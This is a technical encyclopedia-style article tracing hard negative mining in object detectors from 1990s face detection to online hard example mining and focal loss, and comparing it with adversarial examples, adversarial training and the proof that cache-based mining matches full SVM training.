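# Hard negative mining and adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

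## What hard negatives and adversarial examples are

Hard negative mining is a method of training classifiers, especially object detectors, that searches the training data for examples the current model gets wrong or nearly gets wrong, then emphasizes them in further training. The method dates from work on face detection in the 1990s. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them, although a person would still label them correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and called mining "close in spirit" to their own search for such inputs. Both procedures look for a model's mistakes, but mining looks in the existing training data, while the adversarial search looks among altered inputs.

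### Scores, losses and boundaries

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image reaches it as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. With two classes, say "face" and "background", the classifier combines those numbers into a single score, and the sign of the score decides the class. The simplest kind is the linear classifier, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

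$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with simple nonlinear steps between them, but it too ends in scores.

The logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a score into a probability: a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 3 gives 0.95. With more than two classes, the network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how badly the model did on a single example. The usual choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so the loss is close to zero for a confident right answer and has no upper limit for a confident wrong one. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over a training set of labelled examples.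 A test set, which plays no part in training, then shows how well the model does on new data.

Inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, where the model's answer flips. An example's margin is the size of its score, positive if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and negative if it is on the wrong side. A face with a score of 3 has a margin of 3, while a background patch with the same score has a margin of −3. The margin is measured in the model's output, so a larger margin does not always mean that the image itself would have to change more to reach the boundary.

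### Two senses of "hard negative"

A hard example is a training example on which the current model has high loss. Hardness depends on both the example and the model, so an example that is hard now may be easy after another round of training.

The word "negative" comes from object detection, where a model decides whether each of many regions in an image contains the object. Regions with the object are positives and the rest are negatives. A false positive is a negative region that the detector reports as an object. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues, 2018) counts a negative as hard if the detector rates it as positive or ambiguous, such as a hand that it briefly mistakes for a face. The paper's hard positives are objects that the detector misses, such as an actor's face that it misses in one frame but finds in the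 frames before and after.

Hard negative mining is iterative. In *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016), training starts with the faces and a random sample of the background. The model then runs over all the background, and its false positives are added to the training set for the next round. A detection counts as a false positive, even if it partly covers a face, when its overlap with every true face is less than 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

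Dong, Gong and Zhu (2017) extend the definitions to many classes in *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning*. For a class $c$, a hard positive is an image of $c$ that the model gives a low probability of being $c$, and a hard negative is an image of another class that the model gives a high probability of being $c$. A misclassified image can be both. For example, a woollen coat that the model labels as cotton is a hard positive for wool and a hard negative for cotton.

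Other authors use "hard negative" for any example that the model gets badly wrong, whatever its class. Szegedy and colleagues use it for training examples to which the model assigns a low probability when it should assign a high one, so the term covers the missed face as well as the misread hand. *Sequential Hard Mining* (2025), a method for spotting dividing cells, explicitly extends mining to all misclassified training examples, "not only negative training examples". Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, avoided the ambiguity by using "hard example", because their method selects from every class. It is sensible to use "hard example" for the broad sense and "hard negative" for the background patch that looks like a face, because readers could otherwise easily mistake a finding about background patches for one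 about hard examples in general.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". It traces adversarial examples back to well before deep networks, with cases including linear spam filters in 2004.

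That definition sets no limit on the modification, and experiments need one, since anybody can change a classifier's answer by swapping the picture for another. The limit is the perturbation budget, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write as the set of all changes $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

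Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. The most common choice is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single input value; the $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length. A typical budget for small colour photographs is 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, which lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The budget is meant to keep the true label unchanged, but it can be too large to do so. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

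An attack is a procedure for finding a damaging perturbation within the budget. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change the weights to make the loss fall. An attacker who knows the model can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how to change the image to make the loss rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once:

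$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each component of the input moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, no other perturbation within the $L_\infty$ budget raises the loss more. For a neural network, this step only approximates the worst perturbation, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

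Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the changing gradient by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. (The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself.) Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. To test whether the starting point mattered, they ran the attack from 100,000 different starts on a handful of images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they took this as evidence that attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better. This result doesn't rule out a rare point with much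 higher loss that such attacks fail to find.

### Adversarial training and the two accuracies

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of examples the procedure first perturbs the inputs to raise the current model's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

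The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing an example while the weights are held fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as low as possible.

Mining fits into the same notation, which makes the difference plain. A version of it that works by reweighting minimises

$$\sum_i v_i \, L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

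with a large $v_i$ wherever the current loss is high. Mining alters how much each term counts and leaves every $x_i$ where it was. Adversarial training in its basic form counts all terms equally and moves the $x_i$.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on which attack is used. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. A robust accuracy measured by attack is thus an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

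Robust models have so far been less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two using 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard, which tests them with a fixed ensemble of four attacks at the same budget. The robust models had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% clean accuracy. Some of the gap comes from comparing different network designs, and the average loss of clean accuracy shrinks from 12.0 points to 7.6 when robust models are compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

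A network can have high test accuracy and still be wrong in regions very close to ordinary data. Adversarial examples lie in these regions, which are called blind spots.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a linear face detector has 10,000 inputs, the pixels of a 100-by-100 grey image on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Images A and B are both background patches, and a positive score favours "background", so each image's score is also its margin. A scores +3 and B scores −0.5, which makes B a false positive. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 together lower it by 5.

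| | Score | Probability of true class | Loss | Score after attack | Probability after attack | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| Image B | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | −5.5 | 0.004 | 5.50 |

Mining uses the first three columns of figures. B has twenty times the loss of A, so mining selects B and ignores A. But an image that differs from A by at most 0.05 per pixel has more than twice the loss of B. Mining can't find this image by sorting the dataset because the dataset doesn't contain it.

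Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a small change to each input adds up to a large change in the score when there are many inputs. They tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when FGSM changed each pixel by 0.25.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If each pixel of A moves up or down by 0.05 at the toss of a coin, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.05 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the attack's effect. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that, for noise with a limit on each input, the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's effect is, up to a constant, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Here that is 100 / 1 = 100.

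Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured perturbations by straight-line length and found the same gap. To change the answer, a perturbation in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as one in the worst direction, where $d$ is the number of inputs. An attacker who can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the shortest length. For image A the shortest length is 3, or 0.03 per pixel. A single random direction needs about 3 per pixel, three times the whole range from black to white, while a search confined to 100 random dimensions out of the 10,000 needs about 0.3. Both papers extend these results to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the data, and find that deep image networks fit the predictions well. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that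 no small perturbation can change a model's answer.

The example also shows why an input can have low loss and still be vulnerable to attack. If we double every weight and the constant $b$, A's score rises to 6, its probability rises to 0.998, and its loss nearly vanishes. But the attack now lowers the score by 10 instead of 5, and the boundary is still 0.03 per pixel away. The ratio of A's score to the sum of the absolute weights determines how large a change per pixel A can withstand, and training can lower the loss without improving that ratio.

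Hard negative mining ranks existing examples by loss, while an adversarial attack searches the space around them. In a linear model, an attack of a given size reduces every margin by the same amount, so the examples with the smallest margins are misclassified first, and mining ranks examples in the right order of vulnerability. This order isn't guaranteed in a deep network, because the gradient differs from image to image and two images with equal loss can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary. Still, training on hard negatives changes the same weights that leave other images open to attack, which raises the question of whether it also makes those images harder to attack.

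## How mining began in object detection and what it gained

Researchers developed hard negative mining for object detectors because a detector has to reject far more background than it accepts objects. Older detectors slide a small window across the image at many positions and sizes and classify the contents each time. According to Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, one photograph can yield about 100,000 windows. Usually only a handful contain the object. Newer detectors first propose a couple of thousand promising regions and classify only those, but Shrivastava and colleagues note that this can still leave 70 background regions for every object.

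With so many windows, a classifier that wrongly accepts one background window in a thousand produces 100 false alarms per photograph. To average only one, it must reject 99,999 background windows out of 100,000.

Training on a random sample of windows is slow because nearly all of them show sky, wall or grass that the model already rejects. If 100 of the 100,000 windows are hard, a random batch of 128 has only a 12% chance of containing at least one. Felzenszwalb and colleagues likewise note that when training updates the model on one random example at a time, most updates achieve little if most examples are easy.

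### The bootstrap loop of 1994

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, built a detector for upright frontal faces in greyscale images. They could collect faces from archives of portrait photographs. Non-faces were harder to choose, because every square patch that doesn't frame a face is a valid example, and even a few pictures contain too many to store. They therefore started training with a small set of non-faces, which could be quite incomplete, and expanded it after each round by running the detector on random images and adding the patches it mistook for faces.

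They called this a "boot-strap" strategy, and "bootstrapping" remained the usual name for mining for years. (The bootstrap in statistics, which resamples data to estimate uncertainty, is unrelated.) They argued that new examples of this kind steer the classifier away from its current mistakes. They added that the same loop could collect missed faces, although they used it only for negatives.

The detector worked on windows of 19 by 19 pixels. A mask removed the corners and edges, where background often shows, and left 283 pixels. Sung and Poggio started with 1,067 real faces and added mirror images and slightly rotated copies to make 4,150 patterns. They grouped these patterns into six clusters and described each by its centre and the directions in which its members vary. They then ran a version of the detector with only these face clusters over a large set of random images, which produced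 6,189 face-like false alarms. They grouped the false alarms into six non-face clusters, which mark regions that lie close to faces but contain none.

For each new window, the finished detector computes two distances to each of the twelve clusters. One measures distance along the 75 directions in which the cluster varies most, and the other measures distance in the remaining directions. A small neural network uses these 24 numbers to decide whether the window contains a face. By the end of training, it classified all 47,316 training patterns correctly, 43,166 of which were non-faces.

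On 301 good-quality portraits of 71 people, the detector found 96.3% of the faces and raised 3 false alarms. On 23 more varied pictures, most with cluttered backgrounds, it found 79.9% of 149 faces with 5 false alarms. When Sung and Poggio replaced the six non-face clusters with six more face clusters, detection on these 23 pictures fell to 69.6% and false alarms rose to 74. Since both kinds of error grew, the mined patterns must have done more than make the detector reluctant to report a face. But the experiment tested mined patterns only as reference points inside the model, not whether they make better training examples than random negatives.

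### Mined negatives against random ones

Sung (1996), in *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection*, ran that test. One detector went through two rounds of bootstrapping and ended with 4,150 face patterns and over 40,000 non-faces, about 6,000 of them from the second round. The control had the same faces and 40,000 non-faces drawn at random. On 23 cluttered images with 147 faces, the results were:

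| Training negatives | Missed faces | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Random | 15 | 44 | 59 |

Mining removed more than two thirds of the false alarms, but the detector missed eight more faces. Sung attributed the extra misses to mining only negatives while leaving the set of faces unchanged. Raising the score at which a detector reports a face can have a similar effect without any mining. Because Sung compared the two systems at only one setting, the result doesn't show whether mining produced a better decision boundary or only a stricter one. However, the control had an advantage, because it used the non-face clusters that mining had produced for the first detector.

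The thesis also interprets the loop theoretically, as an approximation to active learning, in which a learner chooses its own training examples, ideally the ones about which its current estimate is most uncertain. Computing that uncertainty is often intractable, so Sung treated bootstrapping as a substitute that is easier to compute. It takes the examples the classifier gets wrong as the uncertain ones and ignores those it gets right. Sung warned that actual error and uncertainty may not always coincide. This matters for blind spots because they can lie around patches that the classifier gets right, which this kind of mining ignores.

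### From faces to general objects

A year after the MIT memo, Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, applied the loop to a neural network that worked directly on the pixels of 20-by-20 windows. They started from about 1,050 faces and made 15 variants of each by mirroring it and slightly rotating, shifting and resizing it. Their first 1,000 negatives were images of random pixels. After each round of training, they ran the network on a picture of scenery without faces and added as many as 250 of its false alarms, chosen at random, to the negatives. The 120 scenery pictures contained 146,212,178 windows, and a typical run selected about 8,000 of them, or one in 18,000.

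Rowley and colleagues tested their networks on the same 23 pictures that Sung and Poggio had used, but counted 155 faces in them where Sung and Poggio had counted 149. A single network found 92.9% of the faces but raised 353 false alarms. They then trained a second network, with different starting weights and the scenery pictures in a different order, and accepted a detection only if both networks agreed. Together with some merging of neighbouring detections, this cut false alarms to 15 but lowered the detection rate to 87.1%. Of the same 155 faces, the two versions of Sung and Poggio's detector found 76.8% with 5 false alarms and 81.9% with 13.

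The 353 false alarms show that a mined network can still make many mistakes on new pictures. Two networks rarely made the same mistakes, which Rowley and colleagues attributed partly to mining, because each network selects its own negatives and so develops different biases. The errors that remain after mining therefore depend largely on the particular network, and cannot all come from background patches that really look like faces.

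Dalal and Triggs brought the method to pedestrian detection in 2005. Their detector described each small patch of an image by the strength of its edges in different directions and scored each window by applying a single linear filter to these descriptions. They trained the filter as a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for every example with a margin of at least 1. The detector won the 2006 PASCAL object detection challenge, a yearly contest on photographs of everyday objects.

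Felzenszwalb and colleagues extended this design to deformable part models, which combine a coarse filter for the whole object with finer filters for its parts. The parts may shift from their usual positions at a cost to the score, so that a person can raise an arm without escaping detection. The training procedure keeps a cache of examples and repeats three operations:

- train the model on the cache;
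- drop examples from the cache whose margin is above 1;
- search the images for examples with a margin below 1 and add them.

Sung and Poggio added only windows that the classifier got wrong (margin below 0). The newer rule, from Felzenszwalb and colleagues, also adds windows that the model classifies correctly but by too small a margin. It discards examples that have become easy, so the cache stays small enough to fit in memory. They proved that, for support vector machines, this procedure ends with the same model as training on every window. In practice, they stopped after a fixed number of rounds to save time.

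Writers on detection mostly credit Sung and Poggio with the idea of hard negative mining. Rowley and colleagues adopted the method and named them as its source, and Shrivastava and colleagues date it to Sung and Poggio's work in the mid-1990s, "if not earlier". Felzenszwalb and colleagues cite Dalal and Triggs for the later form of mining, but trace mining back at least to the older bootstrapping methods.

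### Online hard example mining

The move to deep networks interrupted the use of mining. Fast R-CNN, a detector that Girshick published in 2015, trained without mining and still outperformed earlier detectors that used it. Its training took hundreds of thousands of small updates, and pausing them to search many images for false alarms would have made training far slower. Shrivastava and colleagues solved this problem with online hard example mining (OHEM), which searches only the images already in use at each update.

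Fast R-CNN has two parts. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, processes the whole image once and produces a map of features. A smaller network then takes each proposed region's portion of the map, assigns the region to an object class or to background, and adjusts the box around it. Since the regions share the expensive first part, scoring all of them costs relatively little. Each OHEM update proceeds as follows:

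1. Take two images, with about 4,000 proposed regions between them, and compute the loss of every region. The loss counts errors in both the class and the position of the box.
2. In each image, select the region with the highest loss and remove any others that overlap it by more than 0.7. Repeat with the regions that remain.
3. Keep the 64 hardest regions from each image, 128 in all.
4. Compute gradients for those 128 regions only and update the weights.

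Step 2 prevents a single mistake from filling the batch. If the network misreads a lamp as a bottle, dozens of nearly identical boxes around the lamp will all have high loss, and without the removal each would count as a separate error.

The usual sampling scheme already roughly imitated mining. It drew background regions only from those whose overlap with a true object was between 0.1 and 0.5, assuming that regions near an object are the confusing ones. It also filled a quarter of each batch with objects, and changing that share lowered accuracy by about 3 points. OHEM needs neither rule, because if a class gets too little training, its loss rises until its regions enter the batch again.

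Accuracy here means mean average precision. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the score at which the detector reports a box raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall for one class, and the mean runs over all classes. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, with 20 classes, Shrivastava and colleagues obtained these percentages with a smaller network (VGGM) and a larger one (VGG16):

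| Regions used in each update | VGGM | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 128, background only from near objects | 59.6 | 67.2 |
| 128, background from anywhere | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| 2,048, background from anywhere | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| 128 hardest (OHEM) | 62.0 | 69.9 |

For the smaller network, OHEM gained 2.4 points over the usual scheme and 4.8 points over the same scheme without the rule about nearby background. For the larger network, the gains were similar, at 2.7 and 2.4 points, because the rule made almost no difference. On COCO, a larger and more difficult collection, OHEM raised COCO's stricter average precision score from 19.7% to 22.6%.

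The gains were uneven across classes. With the larger network on VOC 2007, average precision rose from 37.8% to 46.5% for bottles and from 68.1% to 75.9% for television screens, but it fell from 74.6% to 71.2% for aeroplanes and from 68.7% to 66.2% for sofas. Shrivastava and colleagues had no explanation for why some classes benefit most. To check whether concentrating on hard regions had worsened performance on easy ones, they measured the average loss over all regions in the training images. OHEM had the lowest average of the schemes they compared, so the network was not simply exchanging one set of errors for another, although an average can hide losses on particular kinds of image, as the aeroplane results suggest.

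With OHEM, each update took about 70% longer. The time rose from 0.13 to 0.22 seconds for the smaller network and from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds for the larger.

### Focal loss as a soft form of mining

Training on 2,048 regions without mining helped, but OHEM remained 1.2 to 1.6 points ahead, as the table shows. This comparison tests whether mining is needed, because easy examples have low loss and small gradients, so a network that trains on everything should concentrate on the hard examples by itself. With two images per update, however, 2,048 is only about half of the available regions. Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the larger network with one image per update, where 2,048 covers practically all of them, and OHEM led by 69.7% to 67.5%.

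A likely reason is the number of easy examples. Suppose that a detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for 99,900 windows and 0.1 for the other 100. The loss is 0.105 for each easy window and 2.30 for each hard one. The easy windows therefore add about 10,500 to the total loss and the hard ones 230, so 98% of the total comes from windows that the detector already classifies correctly.

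Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this imbalance without selecting anything. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right answer:

$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct label, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss is weighted toward hard examples. At $\gamma = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary loss. At $\gamma = 2$ the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for $p = 0.9$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for $p = 0.1$. With this setting, the easy windows in the example above contribute 105 to the total loss and the hard ones 187, so the hard windows' share rises from 2% to 64%.

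The factor changes with the weights too, so it alters the gradient by a somewhat different amount. For a two-class model with a logistic output, the pull on an example's score is the ordinary pull multiplied by

$$(1-p)^{\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{\gamma\,p\log p}{1-p}\right)$$

At $\gamma = 2$ this is about 0.03 for $p = 0.9$ and 1.22 for $p = 0.1$, so the hard example gains a factor of about 42 over the easy one compared with ordinary training.

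In the weighted sum that describes mining by reweighting, OHEM gives the selected regions a weight of 1 and all others 0, while focal loss lowers the weight smoothly as examples get easier, so every example keeps some influence, including those just outside the hardest 128. Both methods are vulnerable to labeling errors. If an annotator overlooks a face, a good detector will report it, and training will treat this correct answer as a confident mistake with a high loss, making the face a hard negative. The different counts of faces in the same 23 test pictures, 149 and 155, show how easily annotators disagree on such cases. Rowley and colleagues reduced the danger by mining only from scenery that contained no faces.

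### How far detectors can do without mining

Searching for hard negatives took up most of the time needed to train a deformable part model, and in 2013 Girshick and Malik, in *Training deformable part models with decorrelated features*, asked how much of that search was necessary. They replaced the support vector machine with a form of linear discriminant analysis. This classic method needs only the average of the object examples $\mu_1$, the average of the background $\mu_0$, and a matrix $S$ that records how the features vary together:

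$$w \propto S^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Training uses only these coarse statistics to represent the background and never compares the model with individual background windows. A researcher can compute the statistics once and reuse them for every class.

Girshick and Malik then restored the missing pieces of the standard method one at a time and measured mean average precision on VOC 2007:

| Training method | Hard negatives | Mean average precision |
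|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis alone | No | 18.0% |
| Same filters, with their strengths, part-shift costs and offsets adjusted | Yes | 24.4% |
| Filters replaced by support vector machines, each trained separately | Yes | 30.7% |
| All parts of the model trained together | Yes | 34.5% |
| Standard deformable part model | Yes | 34.5% |

A detector without any hard negatives reached about half the accuracy of the full method. It came close to another published system, which scored 19.8% with extensive mining. That system needed about four hours on 100 processor cores to train on 600 examples, while discriminant analysis needed under eight minutes on a six-core machine. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of mining, because the step from 18.0% to 24.4% adds both hard negatives and a new way of fitting the model, and the later steps change the fitting again while mining continues.

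The method in the fourth row is useful in practice because it mines hard negatives only in its final stage. It first uses discriminant analysis to locate the parts of each training object, then does a single round of training with hard negatives. It matched the accuracy of the standard method, which repeats the search for hard negatives many times.

Girshick and Malik also varied the number of pictures available for mining. With 200 background pictures instead of about 2,300, the model of the fourth row still reached 32.3%. In a simpler test with a single pedestrian filter, average precision was 29.6% with 2 pictures, 67.4% with 8, 76.2% with 64 and 80% with all 1,218. Discriminant analysis without hard negatives reached 75% on the same task. They concluded that researchers often waste time mining needlessly large collections.

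This is stronger evidence against the need for large image collections than against mining. At 100,000 windows per picture, 200 pictures contain 20 million windows, and the model was trained on the hardest of them. The pedestrian results also suggest that mining helps more on some tasks than others. Coarse statistics were nearly enough to detect upright pedestrians, but they left a gap of 16.5 points on the 20 varied classes of VOC.

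### Small changes to an image

All these experiments tested detectors on photographs that nobody had altered to cause errors. Those in the 1990s measured detection rates and false alarms, and later ones measured average precision. Two details of the early work are still relevant to small perturbations.

Sung and Poggio expected that a face pattern changed slightly in position or brightness would usually still look like a valid face, and that a slightly changed non-face would remain a non-face. Because of this smoothness assumption, they described each class with a few broad clusters, which also cover regions where they had no examples. The assumption is reasonable for the true labels, but adversarial examples show that it can fail for a classifier's predictions.

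Rowley and colleagues came closer to testing altered inputs. They divided each 20-by-20 window into 100 squares of four pixels, replaced one square at a time with random noise, and recorded how much the network's error grew. The networks depended most on the eyes, then on the nose and then on the mouth. Because the noise was random and covered only one small square at a time, the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate perturbations of the whole window.

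Average precision is an even poorer measure of vulnerability to such attacks, because it depends only on the order in which a detector ranks its boxes. A detector can gain several points of average precision by ranking a few false alarms lower, while the images it already classified correctly stay as close to the decision boundary as before.

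## What has been proved about mining, and where the proof stops

Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines, hard negative mining run to completion produces the same classifier as training on all the data. The two methods therefore leave the same adversarial vulnerabilities. But the proof depends on properties that deep networks lack.

### The cache algorithm

Training a support vector machine on a dataset $D$ means finding the weights $w$ that minimise

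$$L_D(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i\in D}\max(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for objects and −1 for background, so $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ is the margin of example $i$. The sum is the total hinge loss. Each example's loss rises linearly from zero as its margin falls below 1. The first term, the regularizer, penalises large weights, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between it and the loss.

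As in the training of part models, an example is hard if its margin is below 1 and easy if it is above 1; at exactly 1 it is neither. The proof needs a more exact statement of the procedure, which starts with a small cache and repeats four steps:

1. Train: find the weights that minimise the objective on the cache alone.
2. Check: search all of $D$ for hard examples, and stop if the cache already contains every one of them.
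3. Shrink: remove any number of easy examples from the cache.
4. Grow: add examples from $D$, including at least one hard example that the cache lacked.

Hard examples may remain at the end, as they will if some labels are wrong. They only have to be in the cache.

### Why the result is exact

Suppose the algorithm stops with weights $w$ and cache $S$. Every example outside the cache has a margin of at least 1 and so a loss of zero, which means that the full objective and the cache objective have the same value at $w$. For any other weights $w'$,

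$$L_D(w') \;\ge\; L_S(w') \;\ge\; L_S(w) \;=\; L_D(w)$$

The first inequality holds because the examples outside the cache can only add loss, and the second holds because $w$ minimizes the objective on the cache. So no other weights do better on the full data. The objective is also strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), so training on the full data would give the same $w$.

The algorithm must stop because the minimum of the cache objective rises in every round. Shrinking the cache leaves the minimum unchanged because the removed examples have zero loss at $w$ and at all weights close to it. So $w$ is still a local minimum, and a local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. Growing the cache raises the minimum because the new hard example adds loss at $w$, and all other weights were already worse than $w$. The same cache can therefore never repeat, and a finite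 dataset has only finitely many subsets. This argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, since $n$ examples have $2^n$ subsets.

Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan's earlier paper, *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, made the guarantee conditional on the cache staying within a memory limit. They updated their detector's model ten times, and towards the end the cache could hold all the hard examples.

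Even for part models, the proof applies only while the arrangement of parts in each object example stays fixed. The detector scores a window by its best arrangement of parts, which keeps the loss convex for background windows but not for objects. Full training alternates between choosing arrangements and retraining, and it can end in different local optima depending on where it starts.

### An example on a line

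In a small example, a classifier has one input, one weight and no constant term, and $C = 10$. The data are a positive example at 2 and negatives at −3, −1 and −0.5. The cache starts with 2 and −3, and the algorithm keeps the positive throughout, as detectors often do.

| Round | Cache | Weight | Minimum of cache objective | Margins of 2, −3, −1 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1, 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
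| 2 | 2, −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2, 3, 1, 0.5 |
| 3 | 2, −1, −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4, 6, 2, 1 |

In each round, the weight is the smallest that gives every cached example a margin of at least 1, because with $C = 10$ any shortfall would add more to the objective than a larger weight does. After round 1, the example at −3 is easy and leaves the cache, while −1 and −0.5 are both hard. The grow step has to add only one of them, and here it adds −1. After round 3 no hard examples remain, and training on all four points also gives a weight of 2.

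The result depends on the definitions of hard and easy. Sung and Poggio's rule, which adds only misclassified examples, would have stopped after round 1 with a weight of 0.5, because that weight already classifies all four points correctly. If the shrink step could remove examples with a margin of exactly 1, it could drop the positive example after round 1, and the argument that the minimum never falls would fail.

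All three weights put the decision boundary at zero, so the boundary never moves in this example. It does move if the classifier has a constant term that the regularizer does not penalize. Training on 2 and −3 then puts the boundary halfway between them, at −0.5, where there is also a negative example. Mining finds that negative, and the boundary moves to 0.75, 1.25 away from the nearest point on either side.

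Mining can make a classifier harder to attack than one trained on a sample that happens to miss the hard negatives. Compared with training on all the data, mining changes only the amount of computation. Both methods produce the same weights, so they have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy under every attack and budget.

### Maximum margin and small perturbations

The link between support vector machines and robustness comes from the regularizer. The straight-line distance from a point to a linear boundary is the size of its score divided by $\|w\|$. If every training example has a margin of at least 1, each one lies at least $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, and minimising $\|w\|$ makes this guaranteed distance as large as possible. In the example with the free constant, the final weight is 0.8, so the distance is 1/0.8 = 1.25. A maximum-margin classifier therefore withstands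 larger perturbations of its closest training point than any other linear classifier does.

Real data often can't be separated by a linear boundary. For that case Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence:

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\| + \sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)$$

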